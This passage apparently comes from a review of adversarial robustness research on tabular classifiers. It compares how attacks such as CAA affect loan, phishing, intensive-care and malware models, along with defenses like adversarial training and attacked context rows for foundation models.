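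Simonetto and colleagues also report that using synthetic rows without adversarial training can beat adversarial training alone, and they give phishing as an example. In the full phishing results, this happened only for TabNet. The two TabNet models involved had overall accuracies of 69.9% and 61.2%, so they too flagged a large share of legitimate addresses.

Some loan models collapsed, giving nearly every request the same answer. Simonetto and colleagues checked the synthetic rows for a cause and found nothing unusual. Every loan model that collapsed completely was a TabNet, including one trained only on real rows, so the network or its training settings seem a more likely cause.

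### Does training on impossible rows help?

Searching for valid adversarial rows is slow, and someone has to write the constraints first. It would be easier to train on rows generated by an ordinary attack designed for images, even if those rows couldn't exist in real data.

It is a mistake to test a model with attacks that ignore the constraints. In *FraudBench*, such an attack left RLN's accuracy on the loan data unchanged at 68.3%, but the attack that respected the constraints cut it to zero.

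How much adversarial training helps differs by domain. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* studied text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. In some cases, training on unrealistic examples protected a model just as well as training on realistic ones, and in others it helped only a little. To try to explain the difference, the researchers examined where the two kinds of example fall in the model's internal representation.

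The loan example suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model relies heavily on the installment. An unrealistic attack lowers the installment alone, while a realistic one lowers it by lengthening the term. Both exploit the same weakness, so training on the unrealistic rows makes the model rely less on the installment, which also helps against the realistic attack. But if the model relies on the term itself, an attack that makes only small numeric changes will never change the term from 36 months to 60, so training on its rows leaves the model exposed to an applicant who chooses the longer term.

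### Training against attackers with a budget in dollars

Kireev and colleagues measure an attack by its cost to the attacker, and they use the same measure in adversarial training. In their version, B(xᵢ) contains either the changes an attacker can afford or only those that would earn a profit.

Which attacks a model is trained against affects how much clean accuracy it loses. If changing cards costs $20, a model trained against every attacker with $20 to spend can't rely on the card for any payment. A model trained only against profitable attacks can still use the card to assess a $15 payment, and has to rely on it less only for larger payments.

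Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy also depends on how much money each error loses. Suppose a hardened detector stops an extra $5,000 of fraud a month but wrongly blocks an additional 1,000 of 100,000 honest payments. If the shop earns $1 on each payment, it loses $1,000 and comes out $4,000 ahead. If it earns $10 on each, it loses $10,000 and would do better with the unhardened detector. A business can't tell which detector would make it more money from a benchmark that reports only percentages.

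### Decision trees and foundation models

The benchmark attacked only neural networks, although without an attack XGBoost ranked rows better than all five networks on four of the five datasets. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* fills part of this gap by running CAA on XGBoost and a random forest, and on two newer models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are foundation models, meaning their developers trained them once, on large numbers of artificial tables, for use on many tasks. To classify a new loan, for example, the user supplies its row along with up to 10,000 past loans and their outcomes, called the context. The model predicts the new loan's outcome by relating its row to the context, without changing the model's weights.

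The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the attack, again for the class that the attacker wants to escape. None of these models had adversarial training.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
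| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were much less robust than STG but about as robust as XGBoost. A bank that replaced XGBoost with TabPFNv2 would therefore not clearly increase its risk from this attack.

The gradient stage of the attack alone would have overstated TabICL's robustness. It left the model with 82.9% accuracy on the phishing data, and the genetic search then reduced this to 20.2%.

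A 2026 test of CatBoost, another tree model, supports the same conclusion. When Silva and colleagues tried to make 737 malicious network connections look harmless, the A2PM attack succeeded on 84.5% of them in 0.16 seconds. The model's robustness score was 13 out of 100 in the worst case, but 65 when their tool averaged over all the attacks that stayed within the rules. That average included an attack that never fooled the model, which a real attacker would have no reason to use. The test covered only one model, so it doesn't show how CatBoost compares with others.

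### Attacks transferred between models

A fraudster without access to the bank's model can still download a foundation model, give it some loan data of his own, and use it as a surrogate to craft attacks. The table shows how well this works against tree models. Each cell gives the target's accuracy in percent, and the last column is for the most damaging surrogate among the other models.

| Target and data | Direct attack | From TabPFNv2 | From TabICL | From the best other model |
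|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, loans | 27.5 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 6.5 (VIME) |
| XGBoost, loans | 10.3 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 (VIME) |
| Random forest, phishing | 48.3 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 76.3 (RLN) |
| XGBoost, phishing | 16.3 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 46.6 (TabTransformer) |
| Random forest, intensive care | 11.0 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 11.9 (TabNet) |
| XGBoost, intensive care | 35.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 60.8 (TabTransformer) |

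The foundation models were useful surrogates, but they were the best choice in only one of six cases. Their advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to train anything.

On the loan data, an attack designed for VIME cut the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while a direct attack on the forest cut it only to 27.5%. The direct attack had full access to the forest, so it must have missed many altered rows that would have fooled the model. On a forest, CAA has to rely on its genetic search alone. The forest's measured robust accuracy was therefore at least 21 points too high, and every robust accuracy figure in this field is likewise only an upper limit.

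Keeping the context rows secret only sometimes protects a foundation model. On the intensive-care data, an attacker with a tenth of TabPFNv2's context cut its accuracy to 36.9%, and an attacker with all of it cut accuracy to 30.8%. On the loan data, accuracy fell to 46.0% when the attacker had a tenth of the context and to 9.2% when the attacker had all of it.

### Putting attacked rows in the context

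A foundation model learns a task from its context, so a defender can harden the context instead of the weights. The method in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* splits the context into five parts. It uses four parts as the context, attacks rows in the fifth, and replaces the originals with the attacked rows, keeping the correct labels. It does this for each part in turn and repeats the process up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the clean row, so no row ends up more than a distance of 0.3 from its original.

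The table shows robust accuracy in percent under CAA, which the defender also used to make the attacked rows.

| Model and data | No defense | Adversarially trained weights | Attacked context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
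| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

Using the attacked context lowered overall accuracy without an attack by at most 2.1 points. The poor results for retraining the weights may be partly due to a very small learning rate, so they don't show that retraining can't work.

Adversarially trained networks were still better on the loan data, where TabTransformer kept about 70% accuracy under attack. On the phishing data, STG scored higher than TabICL under attack (90.0% against 75.6%), but it classified only 86.2% of all unattacked addresses correctly, compared with 95.7% for TabICL, so which model is better depends on how much false alarms matter.

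The defense protected mainly against the attack used to generate the context rows. When the defender generated them with only the gradient stage of CAA, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% accuracy on the phishing dataset against that stage but 25.9% against the full attack, almost the same as without the defense. Testing against the gradient stage alone would have made the defense look effective.

### Kernel machines

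Some models may resist attacks without special training. Yadav and colleagues make this case in 2026 for kernel machines, which score a row x by comparing it with every training row xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · K(x, xᵢ)

K measures how similar two rows are, and αᵢ is a learned weight. The paper tests two models of this kind. Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed similarity measure, while a recursive feature machine also learns which columns should count most. The attack, CaFA, repairs rows using rules mined from the data. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack, with a budget of 0.03.

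| Data | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8 → 38.1 | 92.6 → 36.8 | 95.2 → 56.4 |
| Bank marketing | 87.8 → 80.8 | 89.7 → 85.6 | 89.7 → 66.2 |
| Adult census | 84.3 → 61.3 | 72.4 → 45.4 | 80.8 → 33.7 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude from their image and tabular experiments together that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks. The tabular results don't support this well. At this budget, one kernel machine was the most robust model on the first dataset and the other was on the second. In each case, the remaining kernel machine did about the same as the neural network or worse. The neural network beat both on the third dataset. Both kernel machines beat it on the first two datasets only at the largest budget, 0.075.

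Even these differences are uncertain, because the accuracy after an attack covers only rows that satisfied the mined rules, and those rows differ from model to model. In one test with a smaller budget, the neural network's accuracy on the bank data rose from 87.8% to 90.3% after the first stage of the attack, which couldn't happen if the rows had stayed the same.

### Public rules and short searches

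The evidence on adversarial training for tabular models comes mostly from a few datasets and one attack. The foundation-model study reuses three of the benchmark's five datasets. The same researchers built the benchmark, developed CAA and took part in the foundation-model study.

In these tests, the attacker knows every constraint. A real loan applicant may not know which columns exist, since a lender computes some of them internally and may keep them secret, so the tests are harsher than many real attacks. Short searches, however, make models look more robust than they are. On the phishing data, raising the number of generations in the genetic search from 50 to 200 more than halved the foundation models' robust accuracy.

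The malware results are the most doubtful because the attack had only 100 generations to search 24,222 columns. Simonetto and colleagues call all five malware models completely robust, with or without adversarial training. But on the botnet data, which have far fewer columns, one network that looked robust after 100 generations failed completely after 1,000.
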